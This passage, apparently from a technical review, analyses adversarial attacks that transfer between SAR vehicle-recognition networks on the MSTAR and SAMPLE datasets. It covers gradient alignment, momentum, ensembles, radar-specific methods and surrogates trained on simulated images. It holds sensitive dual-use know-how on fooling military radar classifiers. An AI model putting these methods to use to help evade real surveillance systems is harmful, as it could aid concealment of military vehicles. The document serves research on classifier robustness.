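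### An objection from photographs

An older experiment seems to contradict the alignment account. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines close to zero, yet attacks still transferred. After an untargeted attack made on one network, another network classified only 5 to 39 per cent of the images correctly.

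Part of the answer is that a cosine close to zero can still be well above chance in an image with many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.02 would look like zero in a table but is about eight times as large. The perturbations were also big, averaging about 23 grey levels out of 255, while a budget of 16/255 limits each pixel's change to 16.

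To explain why attacks transfer, Liu and colleagues compared five networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes. They plotted the boundaries around a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries of the correct class nearly coincided for all five networks. Each network's prediction also became wrong after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Large changes in the same direction can therefore fool several networks even when their gradients at the original image have little in common. However, the plots come from a single photograph, and nobody appears to have published similar plots for radar chips.

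VGG-16 misclassified images in a small isolated region close to the original photograph, and the other networks had no such region. An attack that stops there succeeds with a tiny perturbation but fools only VGG-16.

### Small perturbations and unequal budgets

Attacks that look for the smallest change are likely to stop in such places. The MSTAR comparison in the scattering-model paper includes two such attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table shows how often each of six attacks fooled the network on which Peng and colleagues computed it, and how often it fooled the other networks. The rates are percentages, averaged over eight networks. The limits apply to an image of 88 by 88 pixels.

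| Attack | Limit on the change | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | smallest change that works | 99.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepFool | smallest change that works | 96.1 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 1.4/255 for each pixel | 53.8 | 1.3 |
| PGD on few pixels | 96 pixels | 80.4 | 44.3 |
| Speckle-variant attack | overall length of 3.58 | 85.6 | 38.3 |
| Three added scattering centres | three centres | 87.2 | 25.7 |

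The two most successful attacks on the surrogate, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, hardly transfer. Their images lie only just across the decision boundary. Adding faint random noise to the attacked images cut Carlini–Wagner's success rate on the network used to generate them from 99.8 to 19.3 per cent, and DeepFool's from 96.1 to 30.5 per cent. This supports the suspicion that Kim and colleagues' results for these two methods reflect small perturbations as well as overfitting.

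PGD uses its whole budget and still transfers on only 1.3 per cent of the images, compared with about 50 per cent on SAMPLE. The small budget explains much of this. To make the comparison fair, Peng and colleagues set PGD's limit to the average change that three scattering centres make to a pixel. But a scattering centre is a bright spot that changes a few pixels a lot, so averaging over the whole image gives a limit of only 1.4/255, less than a tenth of the usual one. An 88 by 88 perturbation that changes every pixel by this much has an overall length of about 0.48, so the speckle-variant attack could make changes more than seven times as large. The 37-point gap between the two attacks therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a better method.

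The three added centres achieved 25.7 per cent on networks the attacker had not seen. The best surrogate was VGG11, with an average of 33.0 per cent against the other seven networks.

### The same wrong classes

Gradients may align because the networks in these experiments learn from the same images, and some pairs of vehicles may look alike in radar images. If so, different networks would put the boundaries between those vehicles in similar places, and attacks would push images across the same boundaries.

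The errors on MSTAR fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues added scattering centres, which are very different from the pixel patterns in the earlier work, and again found the errors concentrated in a few classes. Each vehicle was mistaken mainly for two to five of the nine other classes, and these were similar for all eight networks. For example, most attacked images of the D7 bulldozer were classified as a ZIL131 truck, a ZSU234 air defence vehicle or a T62 tank under various attacks and networks. When many images of one vehicle were misclassified as another, the reverse was often true.

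Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the data and, more fundamentally, to the vehicles themselves. The evidence that the data matter is strong, since neither the network design nor the attack method changed the pattern much. Their claim about the vehicles has weaker support. The ground around each MSTAR vehicle can reveal its class, so two classes might be easy to confuse because their backgrounds are similar. Separating the effect of the vehicle from that of the background would require radar images of the same vehicles on different ground, to see whether the same classes are still confused.

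One result does suggest that attacks work better on the vehicle than on the background. In a smaller test with 100 images, the group added a single scattering centre and varied where the search for its best position began. Searches that began on the vehicle or its shadow fooled the networks on 45.6 per cent of the images on average, compared with 20.9 per cent for searches that began on the background. A single centre is about the same size anywhere in the image, so the test largely avoids the differences in area that make Kim and colleagues' regions hard to compare. But these are white-box success rates, whereas Kim's group measured transfer, so the vehicle may still be a poor place to attack when the network is unknown.

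Different networks can also assign the same wrong class to a perturbed photograph. When Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets in their experiment first mistook it for an orange. This may happen more often with radar images. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Shallow-Feature Attack on SAR Images* (2023), Chen and colleagues observed that adversarial examples often transferred better between networks on radar images than on optical ones.

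### Momentum, transformed images and ensembles

If attacks fail to transfer because they depend on peculiarities of the surrogate, the remedy is to average those peculiarities out. Researchers have averaged over the steps of the attack, altered copies of the image, and several surrogates. They developed the basic methods for photographs before 2020, and most radar methods build on them.

Momentum averages over steps. Plain PGD uses only the current gradient, while the momentum method adds it to a running total:

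total after step t+1 = μ · (total after step t) + (current gradient, scaled to a standard size)

The attack then moves each pixel by the sign of the total. With μ = 1, the old gradients keep their full weight. In the earlier example, PGD darkened a pixel for six steps and then brightened it for four. With momentum and gradients of equal strength, the total is six units towards darker after six steps and still two after ten, so the pixel keeps getting darker until it reaches its limit. The reversal doesn't change the pixel's direction, as if it were only a local irregularity of the surrogate's loss. If the reversal was real, the attack on the surrogate gets slightly worse.

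In the first version of their paper on image warping, Zhang and colleagues attacked five networks directly on MSTAR. The momentum method succeeded on 71.3 per cent of the images and PGD on 74.3 per cent. This white-box comparison does not measure whether momentum helps transfer, but it shows that a method designed for transfer should not be judged by its white-box success rate.

An attacker can also average the gradient over several altered copies of the chip, which keeps what the copies' gradients have in common. The translation-invariant method uses copies shifted by a few pixels. Shifting the image shifts the gradient by about the same amount, so blurring a single gradient gives almost the same result. The blur makes the perturbation vary slowly from pixel to pixel and removes fine patterns that suit the filters of one particular network.

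*SAIPAS* lists translation-invariant gradients among the main techniques for transfer in radar work, along with methods that focus on an image's low-frequency content, its coarse structure. Smooth perturbations also survive image processing better. When Peng and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to the attacked MSTAR images, the success rate of PGD on its own network fell from 53.8 to 12.1 per cent, while that of the speckle-variant attack, which blurs its gradient over a 15-by-15-pixel window, fell only from 85.6 to 83.4 per cent. The speckle-variant attack's larger budget may explain some of this difference.

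Peng and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest measurement of how much methods designed for transfer add, comparing attacks on SAMPLE with the same surrogate, victims, images and budget. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the best average was about 28 points above PGD's. PGD's results therefore understate the risk to a network whose training data the attacker has. The paper also introduces a transferability estimation attack designed for surrogates trained on simulated images.

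Ensembles average over surrogates. In the three-pixel example, the attacker changed the third pixel in the wrong direction because the surrogate's gradient there was 0.5 and the victim's was −1. If the attacker adds a second surrogate with the gradient (1, −1, −2), the two gradients sum to (3, −2, −1.5). The signs now match the victim's on every pixel, so the transfer attack gains as much as a white-box attack. The benefit depends on the surrogates having different errors, because three networks whose gradients all had the wrong sign on the third pixel would be no better than one.

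Liu and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their five networks in turn and attacking the average of the other four. The left-out network classified at most 6 per cent of the images correctly, even though the perturbations were smaller than in the single-network attacks (about 17 grey levels instead of 23). Radar researchers have little comparable evidence on how many different surrogates an attacker needs. Such evidence would be useful because single surrogates give very uneven results on SAMPLE, and attacks using two together might transfer to more networks.

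TAN, a radar method from 2023, gets a similar effect by training two networks against each other. The generator produces perturbations and the attenuator is trained to weaken them, so the generator has to learn perturbations that still work after being weakened. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation for a new image in one pass, whereas PGD has to compute a new series of gradients for each image.

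### Methods made for radar images

The speckle-variant attack (2022) also comes from Peng's group. Speckle is partly random, so a perturbation that depends on the exact speckle pattern of one image exploits something with no lasting connection to the vehicle. The attack manipulates the speckle pattern while computing the perturbation, which it confines to the target region. Its 38.3 per cent in the MSTAR comparison comes from a variant that limits the overall length of the perturbation. The update rule given for that variant includes the blurred gradient and the restriction to a region, but no change to the speckle. The figure may therefore reflect the effect of blurring more than that of manipulating speckle. Wan and colleagues (2024) later combined speckle with momentum.

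Another group of methods uses the surrogate's intermediate layers. These layers turn the image into a series of feature maps, arrays that record where the network has found a certain edge, corner or texture. According to *SAIPAS*, researchers noticed that attacks transfer better if they push these maps as far as possible from those of the original image. Different networks may well detect the same edges and corners, even if their final layers combine these features differently.

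*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Shallow-Feature Attack on SAR Images* applies this to the earliest layers. The attack is targeted, with the BTR60 armoured carrier as the class the victim should report. It works in three stages:

1. It makes several copies of the image with randomly chosen pixels set to zero, and averages the gradients at the first pooling layer (an early layer that shrinks the feature maps). Features that matter in all copies get a large average gradient.
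2. It multiplies the average gradient by the feature maps, which gives the critical features. It does the same for an image of a real BTR60.
3. It changes the original image so that its critical features approach those of the BTR60. At the same time it moves the network's final scores towards BTR60 and away from the correct class.

With one surrogate, the attack raised the success rate on unseen networks by an average of 3.73 points over the attacks it was compared with. Combined with an ensemble, it raised the rate by 4.61 points, so the two techniques seem to overlap only partly and to remove somewhat different peculiarities. Both gains are much smaller than the 28 points on SAMPLE, though that figure is for untargeted attacks against a plain PGD baseline.

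SRAW, the warping attack of January 2026, moves the vehicle's reflections while mostly preserving their brightness. Zhang and colleagues place a grid of control points over the chip and use the surrogate's gradient to choose where to move each point. The rest of the image shifts smoothly with the points. Points on the vehicle may move only a little, and those on the background may move further, because the group found that SAR networks rely on the background more than they should. The method also uses momentum and averages its gradient over several warped copies.

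In the white-box test on five MSTAR networks, SRAW succeeded on 78.4 per cent of the images and PGD, the best of the six other attacks, on 74.3 per cent. The unstated limit on how much the conventional attacks could change each pixel was probably near 8/255, because one gradient-sign step changed the images by about 7/255 on average. SRAW has no such limit, since moving a bright point by one pixel can change two pixels by almost the full scale.

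The first version of the paper also states that SRAW transfers better than existing attacks. It reports that attacks generated on one network reduced the accuracy of the others by 73.33 per cent on average. That is surprisingly close to the white-box success rate, whereas PGD on SAMPLE was about half as successful on other networks. One possible reason is that warping damages the image for any network, regardless of the surrogate, but the paper doesn't test this with a random warp of the same size. It also gives no transfer rates for the competing attacks, so the size of the claimed advantage is unknown. A later version covers eight networks but reports only white-box success rates, and its abstract no longer includes the claim about transfer.

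MAS-PD, another radar method, focuses on vision transformers. One reason to study them is that attacks from the ResNets had low success rates against Swin on SAMPLE.

### Why the gains cannot be ranked

Ranking these methods by their gains would mean very little. The best method on SAMPLE adds 28 points and the shallow-feature attack about four, but the shallow-feature attack has to produce one particular wrong class, while the methods on SAMPLE may produce any. SRAW also adds four points, but that is a white-box gain.

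Even two untargeted transfer attacks can be hard to compare if they come from different papers. The starting success rate matters, because a rise from 50 to 54 per cent removes 8 per cent of the victim's remaining correct answers, while a rise from 90 to 94 per cent removes 40 per cent. The gain also depends on the baseline, since a new method improves more on a single gradient-sign step than on momentum combined with transformed images. The victims differ too, and a sophisticated attack has less of an advantage over plain noise when the noise already fools the victim.

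Papers also differ in which images they count. Zhang and colleagues count only those that the victim classified correctly before the attack, while Kim and colleagues count only those that fooled the surrogate.

To show which method is better, a comparison must use the same networks, images and limits. A common limit is hard to set when one attack adds noise, another adds reflectors and a third moves pixels. Peng and colleagues tried to equalize the limits in their MSTAR experiment but gave one attack seven times the overall change of another. A gain of three or four points may also be due to chance, depending on how many images and training runs it is based on.

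### Targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the image crosses any boundary of the correct class, while a targeted attack must move the image into the region of one chosen class. Two networks can have the same boundary around "tank" but assign different classes to images just outside it. A shared boundary around the correct class is therefore enough for an untargeted attack to transfer, but it may not help a targeted one.

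On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks on a single network always produced the intended label on that network, but on other networks they did so for only 0 to 4 per cent of the images. In the plane of perturbations around an image of an anemone fish, each network produced at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so no perturbation in that plane, however large, could produce the rest. Attacking four networks together raised the targeted success rate on a fifth to between 11 and 46 per cent.

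The group also submitted its targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose training data and model it did not know. Of the images made with VGG-16 alone, 57 per cent received labels unrelated to their content, but only 2 per cent received a label close to the intended one. The figures were 76 and 18 per cent for images made with an ensemble. The researchers judged by eye whether a label was close, because the service used its own list of labels.

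MSTAR has nine wrong classes, compared with 999 in ImageNet, so an attack will hit the target by accident much more often. If an untargeted attack fools the victim on 52 per cent of the images and the errors spread evenly, each wrong class receives about 6 per cent. If the errors are split evenly among only three classes, each of those receives about 17 per cent and the other six receive none. A targeted success rate of 17 per cent could therefore be a real achievement if the target is one of those six, but no improvement on the untargeted attack if it is one of the three.

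This makes results for a single target class hard to interpret. The shallow-feature attack always aims for the BTR60. It may be easy to make a classifier mistake the related BTR70 for a BTR60, while the D7 bulldozer is usually misclassified as other vehicles. CL-TAA (2025) is a more recent attempt at targeted transfer on radar images. Measuring what such methods add would require success rates for all 90 pairs of true and intended classes, along with the rate at which an untargeted attack of the same size produces each pair.

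## What happens when the attacker has only simulated radar images?

An attacker without the victim's training images can train a surrogate model on simulated ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on the SAMPLE dataset in 2024. With PGD and a ResNet-18 surrogate, using simulated instead of real training images cut the average success rate from 51.9 to 25.0 per cent. A method the group designed for this setting raised it to 47.4 per cent. But SAMPLE's simulated images match the real ones unusually well, so an attacker with poorer simulations might do worse.

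### From vehicle model to perturbation

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker builds digital models of the vehicles and simulates radar images of each one from many directions.
2. He trains a surrogate model to tell the simulated vehicles apart.
3. He takes a simulated image x_sim of the vehicle he wants to protect and computes a perturbation δ on the surrogate.
4. He adds δ to the real image x_real that the victim model f receives.

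The attack succeeds if f(x_real + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct class. The attacker calculates δ without using any real image or any output from the victim classifier. In the experiments, δ is added to the real image on a computer, and getting the pattern into another country's radar image is a separate problem.

The main argument for this setting is that the attacker knows his own vehicles and ground. The radar's viewing direction is harder to know, but Peng and colleagues expect him to work it out from the orbit if the radar is on a satellite, or from the direction of the signals he receives if it is on an aircraft. The radar's operator can run the same attack as a test. Because the operator knows the radar's exact settings and the classifier, this simulated adversary can be stronger than any outsider.

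A good simulation also needs the reflective properties of each material on the vehicle. *SAIPAS* used real images from MSTAR because it lacked a simulator that could handle a wide mix of materials.

The surrogate must distinguish the attacker's own vehicles from the other classes on the victim's list, so the attacker also needs to model vehicles he may not have. Five of SAMPLE's ten vehicles are Soviet designs (2S1, BMP2, BTR70, T72 and ZSU234) and five are American (the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 cargo carrier). An army that uses only one of these groups would have to model the other from photographs, captured vehicles or published plans.

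### The SAMPLE pairs

SAMPLE's public set has 1,345 pairs of real and simulated images, from 96 pairs for the BTR70 to 178 for the M548. Both images in a pair show the same vehicle from the same direction. The azimuth, the direction of view around the vehicle, ranges from 10 to 80 degrees. The elevation, the radar's angle above the horizon as seen from the vehicle, ranges from 14 to 17 degrees. The real images come from the MSTAR measurements.

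According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the developers began with the MSTAR programme's computer models of vehicles. They corrected errors and rejected several vehicles whose models lacked detail or major parts. They then adjusted each remaining model to match photographs and notes of one vehicle, identified by its serial number.

Simulated images reproduce the ground less faithfully than the vehicles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), which studies how to train on simulated images and recognize real ones, notes that simulated ground differs noticeably from real ground in speckle and brightness.

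These differences are enough to make a network misclassify real images. Peng and colleagues trained three surrogates on the simulated images, and all three classified more than 99.9 per cent of those images correctly. On the real images, ResNet-18 classified 66.5 per cent correctly, ResNet-34 58.3 per cent and ConvNeXt 45.6 per cent.

### How much of the success remains

The table compares six attacks on the victims described earlier, which were all trained on real images. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 and the perturbation budget is 16/255. Success rates are averages in per cent. The cross-domain attack (CDA) and the beyond-ImageNet attack (BIA) each train a second network to generate the perturbations. DF-UA and CS-UA each produce one fixed perturbation for all images.

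| Attack | Surrogate trained on real images | Surrogate trained on simulated images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.9 | 25.0 | 52 |
| Translation-invariant | 78.7 | 42.5 | 46 |
| CDA | 79.5 | 39.5 | 50 |
| BIA | 79.0 | 41.1 | 48 |
| DF-UA | 47.5 | 28.2 | 41 |
| CS-UA | 48.0 | 25.7 | 46 |

Every attack loses 41 to 52 per cent of its success rate. Methods designed for transfer still outperform PGD, and the best of them fools the victim classifiers on about two images in five.

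Random noise at the same budget caused errors on less than 1 per cent of the images for every victim, so nearly all of PGD's 25 per cent is due to the computed pattern. The translation-invariant attack produces smooth perturbations, so a smooth random pattern of the same size would be a better control for it, because such a pattern may disturb a classifier more than fine noise does.

The loss also depends on the surrogate. For ResNet-34, PGD's average drops from 49.6 to 17.6 per cent, a relative loss of 64 per cent. For ConvNeXt it drops from 53.4 to 39.0 per cent, but the lower figure includes the ConvNeXt victim and the higher one does not, because there surrogate and victim were the same network. Over the same ten victims, ConvNeXt's average falls to 34.8 per cent, a relative loss of 35 per cent. (The same correction hardly changes the figure for ResNet-18.)

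The attacker's lack of real images protects some victim networks far more than others. The success rate of attacks made with ResNet-18 falls from 55.3 to 11.3 per cent against MobileNetV2, but rises by one or two points against Swin and ConvNeXt. Peng and colleagues don't explain these two exceptions. An operator using either network would have gained no protection from this particular attack by keeping the real images secret.

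The experiment also suggests that an attacker who learned the victim's architecture and copied it could gain a great deal or nothing. Attacks built on a ConvNeXt trained on simulated images fool the ConvNeXt trained on real ones on 81.6 per cent of the images, their highest rate against any victim. Attacks built on a ResNet-18 trained on simulated images fool the ResNet-18 trained on real ones on only 19.9 per cent, which is below their average.

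### Estimating transfer without the victim

An attacker with only simulated images cannot measure how well his surrogate's gradient aligns with the victim's, because he has access to neither the victim model nor the real image. Peng and colleagues' transferability estimation attack instead uses a score computed from simulated images alone, and changes the surrogate to raise that score.

Two differences separate the gradients. The networks are different, and one gradient belongs to a simulated image while the other belongs to a real one. The score has a term for each:

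data similarity = cos(gradient of the new surrogate at x_sim, gradient of the new surrogate at x_sim + noise)

model similarity = cos(gradient of the new surrogate at x_sim, gradient of the original surrogate at x_sim)

score = ½ · (data similarity + model similarity)

Here cos measures gradient alignment, as before, and the new surrogate is the version the attacker is trying to improve. The noisy copy of the simulated image replaces the real image that the attacker lacks. It doesn't look much like a real radar image, but a gradient that changes little when random noise is added may also change little between simulated and real images.

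Suppose the new surrogate's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) at a simulated image of three pixels and (1.5, −1, −1) at the noisy copy. The data similarity is 0.74. If the original surrogate's gradient at the simulated image was (1, −2, 0.5), the model similarity is 0.81 and the score is about 0.78.

Data similarity alone would be a poor goal, because a classifier could score perfectly on it without having learned anything about vehicles. For example, a two-class classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels has a gradient along the same line at every image. Model similarity keeps the new surrogate close to the original, which learned from the simulated vehicles. The original's gradients are worth keeping because their cosine with the victims' gradients at the real images, averaged over the eleven victims, was slightly positive for most of the 1,345 pairs.

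The attacker improves the surrogate in two stages. He first fine-tunes it for another 20 passes through the simulated images, using an objective that combines correct classification with data similarity. He then freezes the weights and searches for the two architecture settings that give the highest score.

One of these settings concerns the activation function, which processes the numbers passed from layer to layer. The usual one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1, and a small disturbance can switch part of the gradient on or off. The method uses a smooth alternative:

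Softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

A small β makes the curve smoother. For ResNet-18, the search gave β = 3.25. At that value, if noise moves a number inside the network from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope changes from 0.42 to 0.58, whereas ReLU's slope would change from 0 to 1.

The other setting, ξ, concerns skip connections, which add the input of each block of layers in a ResNet to the block's output. The method first multiplies the block's output by ξ, a factor between 0 and 1, so that a larger share of the gradient flows through the skip connection. The search gave ξ = 0.75 for both ResNets.

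The attacker must also decide how much noise to add. With almost no noise, the gradients at the two images are nearly identical and any network scores high, while too much noise makes any network score low. Peng and colleagues used no real images to choose the level for fine-tuning, picking one at which the data similarity was about 0.5. For ResNet-18, this was a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the attack's budget.

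The score was tested on ResNet-18 with 100 random combinations of β and ξ. Its correlation with the average success rate was 0.85 before fine-tuning and 0.94 after. For data similarity alone, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.77. An attacker can therefore use the score to choose between versions of one network. The test doesn't show that the score works for choosing between different designs, and an attacker can't infer the success rate from a high score.

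### What the method adds

The full method raises PGD's average from 25.0 to 47.4 per cent for ResNet-18, from 17.6 to 46.1 for ResNet-34 and from 39.0 to 52.7 for ConvNeXt. Peng and colleagues compared it with up to seven existing ways of improving a surrogate, the best of which reached 32.1, 34.6 and 44.6 per cent respectively.

Fine-tuning and the search both contribute. For ResNet-18, fine-tuning alone gives 35.1 per cent. Adding a search that uses only data similarity raises this by less than four points, while a search that uses the complete score raises it by about twelve. Results also vary between fine-tuning runs. In a separate comparison with five runs, the full method averaged 45.2 per cent, slightly below the main result.

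The improved averages are close to PGD's averages with surrogates trained on real images. Results for individual victims differ much more, as the following table shows for ResNet-18 surrogates (in per cent).

| Victim model | Real images | Simulated images | Simulated images, improved surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 51.5 | 22.1 | 44.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 53.1 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.3 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
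| RegNet | 57.0 | 18.1 | 43.1 |
| EfficientNet | 60.2 | 17.3 | 54.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.9 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.6 (itself) | 19.9 | 35.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 28.6 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 42.0 | 44.3 | 67.6 |
| Vision Transformer | 60.5 | 32.9 | 62.0 |
| VGG16 | 48.7 | 21.5 | 49.1 |

The improved surrogate fools Swin more than twice as often as the surrogate trained on real images does, but it fools ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 only about half as often. The method adds only two points against DenseNet-121, and it loses one point when ConvNeXt is the surrogate. So the method does not simply make up for the attacker's lack of real images.

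The comparison of averages also favours the surrogate trained on simulated images, because only that surrogate received special treatment. When both use the translation-invariant attack, ResNet-18 trained on real images has a success rate of 78.7 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the improved version trained on simulated images. Even with a strong attack method, then, having real images raises the attacker's success rate by 22.5 percentage points.

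The gain from improving the surrogate also depends on the attack. With the translation-invariant attack, it is 29 points for ResNet-34 but only 6 for ConvNeXt, where fine-tuning accounts for almost all of the gain. ConvNeXt still has the highest result of the three, at 58.3 per cent. A better surrogate can also let an attacker who needs an inconspicuous pattern use a smaller perturbation budget. With the translation-invariant attack, the original ResNet-34 reaches 54.5 per cent at 24/255, and the improved one exceeds that at 16/255.

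### Better recognition, worse transfer

Peng and colleagues tested whether a model that recognizes real vehicles better also makes a better surrogate. It might, since such a model seems to have learned what simulated and real images have in common. They compared several versions of ResNet-18, all trained on simulated images. Two versions use known techniques for improving recognition. Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images, and dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. The figures are percentages, and those for the modified versions are averages over five runs.

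| Version of the surrogate | Real images recognized | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 25.0 |
| With noise augmentation | 90.9 | 17.6 |
| With dropout | 81.1 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned for transfer | 77.4 | 36.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with architecture search | 46.8 | 45.2 |

Noise augmentation gives the best recognition of real images but the worst transfer. The full transfer method does the opposite, recognizing less than half of the real images. Unexpectedly, ConvNeXt was also the worst of the three original surrogates at recognizing real images but the best at fooling other networks.

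The result is less surprising given that the surrogate never has to classify a real image during the attack. The attack uses only the surrogate's gradients at simulated images, which the surrogate classifies almost perfectly. Transfer depends on the direction that leads an image across a decision boundary. This direction can differ between two networks even if they place every image on the same side of the boundary and so give it the same label.

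Noise augmentation and fine-tuning both use noisy copies of the simulated images, but augmentation makes transfer worse and fine-tuning makes it better. Augmentation trains the network to classify the copies correctly, whereas fine-tuning trains it to have the same gradient on them. How the attacker uses the noise evidently matters more than whether he uses it. Fine-tuning also improves recognition by 11 points, so better recognition and better transfer don't always conflict.

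A surrogate's accuracy on real images is a poor guide to how well attacks computed on it will work, so an attacker can't reliably choose the best surrogate by testing each one on a few real images. On SAMPLE, the most accurate of the five surrogates was the version with noise augmentation, which produced the least effective attacks. The poor accuracy of networks trained on simulated images also doesn't protect an operator against attacks computed on them.

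### How close the test is to a real attack

SAMPLE is an easier case than an attacker would meet in the field. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) criticize it because its computer models represent the very vehicles in the real images, down to their equipment, and no class includes a second vehicle of the same type. They also object that the azimuth range leaves out views from directly in front, behind and the side, and that the developers shifted each real image to put the vehicle exactly where it was in the simulated one. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) repeat the objection that such a close match is unlikely in operations.

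These critics have recognition in mind, where a force must identify someone else's vehicles. Their objection to the computer models is weaker when an attacker wants to protect his own tank, because he can model that particular tank. The objection still applies to vehicles he doesn't own, and his model would become outdated as soon as the crew turned the turret or stowed equipment differently.

The objection about the shifts is more serious for an attack, because aligning a real image by shifting it requires its simulated partner, and an attacker cannot control how the victim's system crops its chips. If a perturbation alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels, a one-pixel misalignment reverses every change. Smooth perturbations should tolerate such errors better, which would favour the translation-invariant attack. Peng and colleagues describe no test with misaligned images.

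Camus and colleagues tested how much recognition depends on alignment and matching vehicles. They used real images that had not been shifted into alignment and added MSTAR images of other T72s and BMP2s. The highest accuracy among ten training methods fell from 91 to 49 per cent. When they also shifted the simulated training images at random by up to five pixels each way, the highest accuracy rose to 66 per cent. Misalignment seems to explain a large part of the fall, although the group changed the alignment and the vehicles at the same time.

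They also built a simulated dataset of the kind an attacker without privileged information might produce. They used generic materials and computer models of MSTAR's ten vehicles from the internet, and the dataset took two weeks to produce on two ordinary computers. The models contained many errors. The truck was 40 cm too long, the bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position, and a wooden log on the air defence vehicle had the properties of metal. A plain ResNet-18 trained on these images recognized 23.5 per cent of MSTAR's test images, compared with 63.8 per cent in the corresponding SAMPLE experiment.

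Careful training made up for much of this. Camus and colleagues randomly varied the ground, the radar's resolution and noise, the vehicle's position and some of its bright points, and also trained on attacked images. With a larger network and averaged predictions, accuracy rose to 75.3 per cent. Simpler training was much more sensitive to the brightness of the simulated ground. With random shifts alone, ResNet-18's accuracy was 43.1 per cent when the ground was about as bright as in MSTAR, but 25.5 per cent when it was about a third as bright. An attacker who knows the ground on which his vehicle stands has an advantage here.

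None of these figures can be converted into an attack success rate, since recognition can improve while transfer gets worse, and vice versa. They do give context for the 90.9 per cent for noise augmentation. In Camus and colleagues' experiments, noise combined with dropout helped greatly on SAMPLE but reduced accuracy with the models from the internet. The contrast between recognition and transfer might therefore differ on less closely matched data.

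Peng and colleagues also made the attack easier by computing the perturbation for each real image on a simulated image from the same azimuth and elevation. In the field, the attacker would have to predict both angles before the radar took its picture. Exact pairing may not be crucial for weak attacks, because the fixed perturbation DF-UA needs no pairing and still did slightly better than PGD (28.2 against 25.0 per cent). The stronger methods compute a new perturbation for each image, and it is unknown how quickly they fail as the angles drift apart.

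The surrogate also had the same ten classes as the victim. This probably helps the attacker, because a network's decision boundaries depend on the classes it has to separate. For example, a network trained to tell a T72 from an M1 may not have learned what distinguishes a T72 from a T62.

The victim classifiers were also trained on the attacked images. A held-out test was possible, since other researchers split SAMPLE into 806 pairs at elevations of 14 to 16 degrees for training and 539 pairs at 17 degrees for testing.

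Peng and colleagues ran a limited test of how different training data affects transfer. They trained surrogates on a random 70 per cent of the simulated images and victims on a random 70 per cent of the real ones. Transfer got worse, but the improved surrogates kept their advantage over the original ones. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart. The mismatch was mild because the vehicles, the ground and the range of angles stayed the same. If the two selections were independent, the surrogate still trained on simulated counterparts of about 70 per cent of the victim's training images. Even this mismatch reduced transfer, which is a reason to expect a larger loss with data from a different source.

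Adding artificial speckle to the simulated training images, or blurring them, did no such harm, and success rates stayed about the same or rose slightly. Peng and colleagues conclude that the vehicle's reflecting structure matters most and that the simulation may not have to be so exact in other respects. But both changes left the bright reflections roughly where they were, so the test cannot show what happens when the structure itself is wrong. The SAMPLE developers had suggested a more direct experiment, gradually reducing the accuracy of the doors, hatches and equipment in the vehicle models. They suggested it for studying recognition, but it would also show how accurate an attacker's vehicle models need to be.

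### Later attacks from simulated data

*Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage to the approach used in the transferability estimation attack. After ordinary fine-tuning, the method generates a uniformly distributed substitute dataset and trains the surrogate on it, with a penalty that smooths the surrogate's decision boundaries. It then changes the activation functions and skip connections while keeping the weights fixed. They report better transfer than existing methods with a range of attacks. However, a better surrogate does not change how favourably the simulated images match the real ones, so the main doubts about the setting remain.

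*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability With Intermediate Layer Feature Attack* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more varied data, using five radar datasets with ground vehicles, ships and landscapes. They train a small generator on simulated images to suppress the features in a surrogate network's intermediate layers. Another module directs the attack towards features that do not depend on the type of data. They tested transfer both between networks and between kinds of data.

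On MSTAR, Wan and colleagues report that the method improves success across kinds of data by 43.7 to 48.9 per cent. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains. From a starting rate of 30 per cent, a relative gain of 45 per cent would give 43.5 per cent, while a gain of 45 points would give 75 per cent. The result suggests that simulated data can be useful beyond SAMPLE's matched pairs, but it does not measure the risk to an unknown system.

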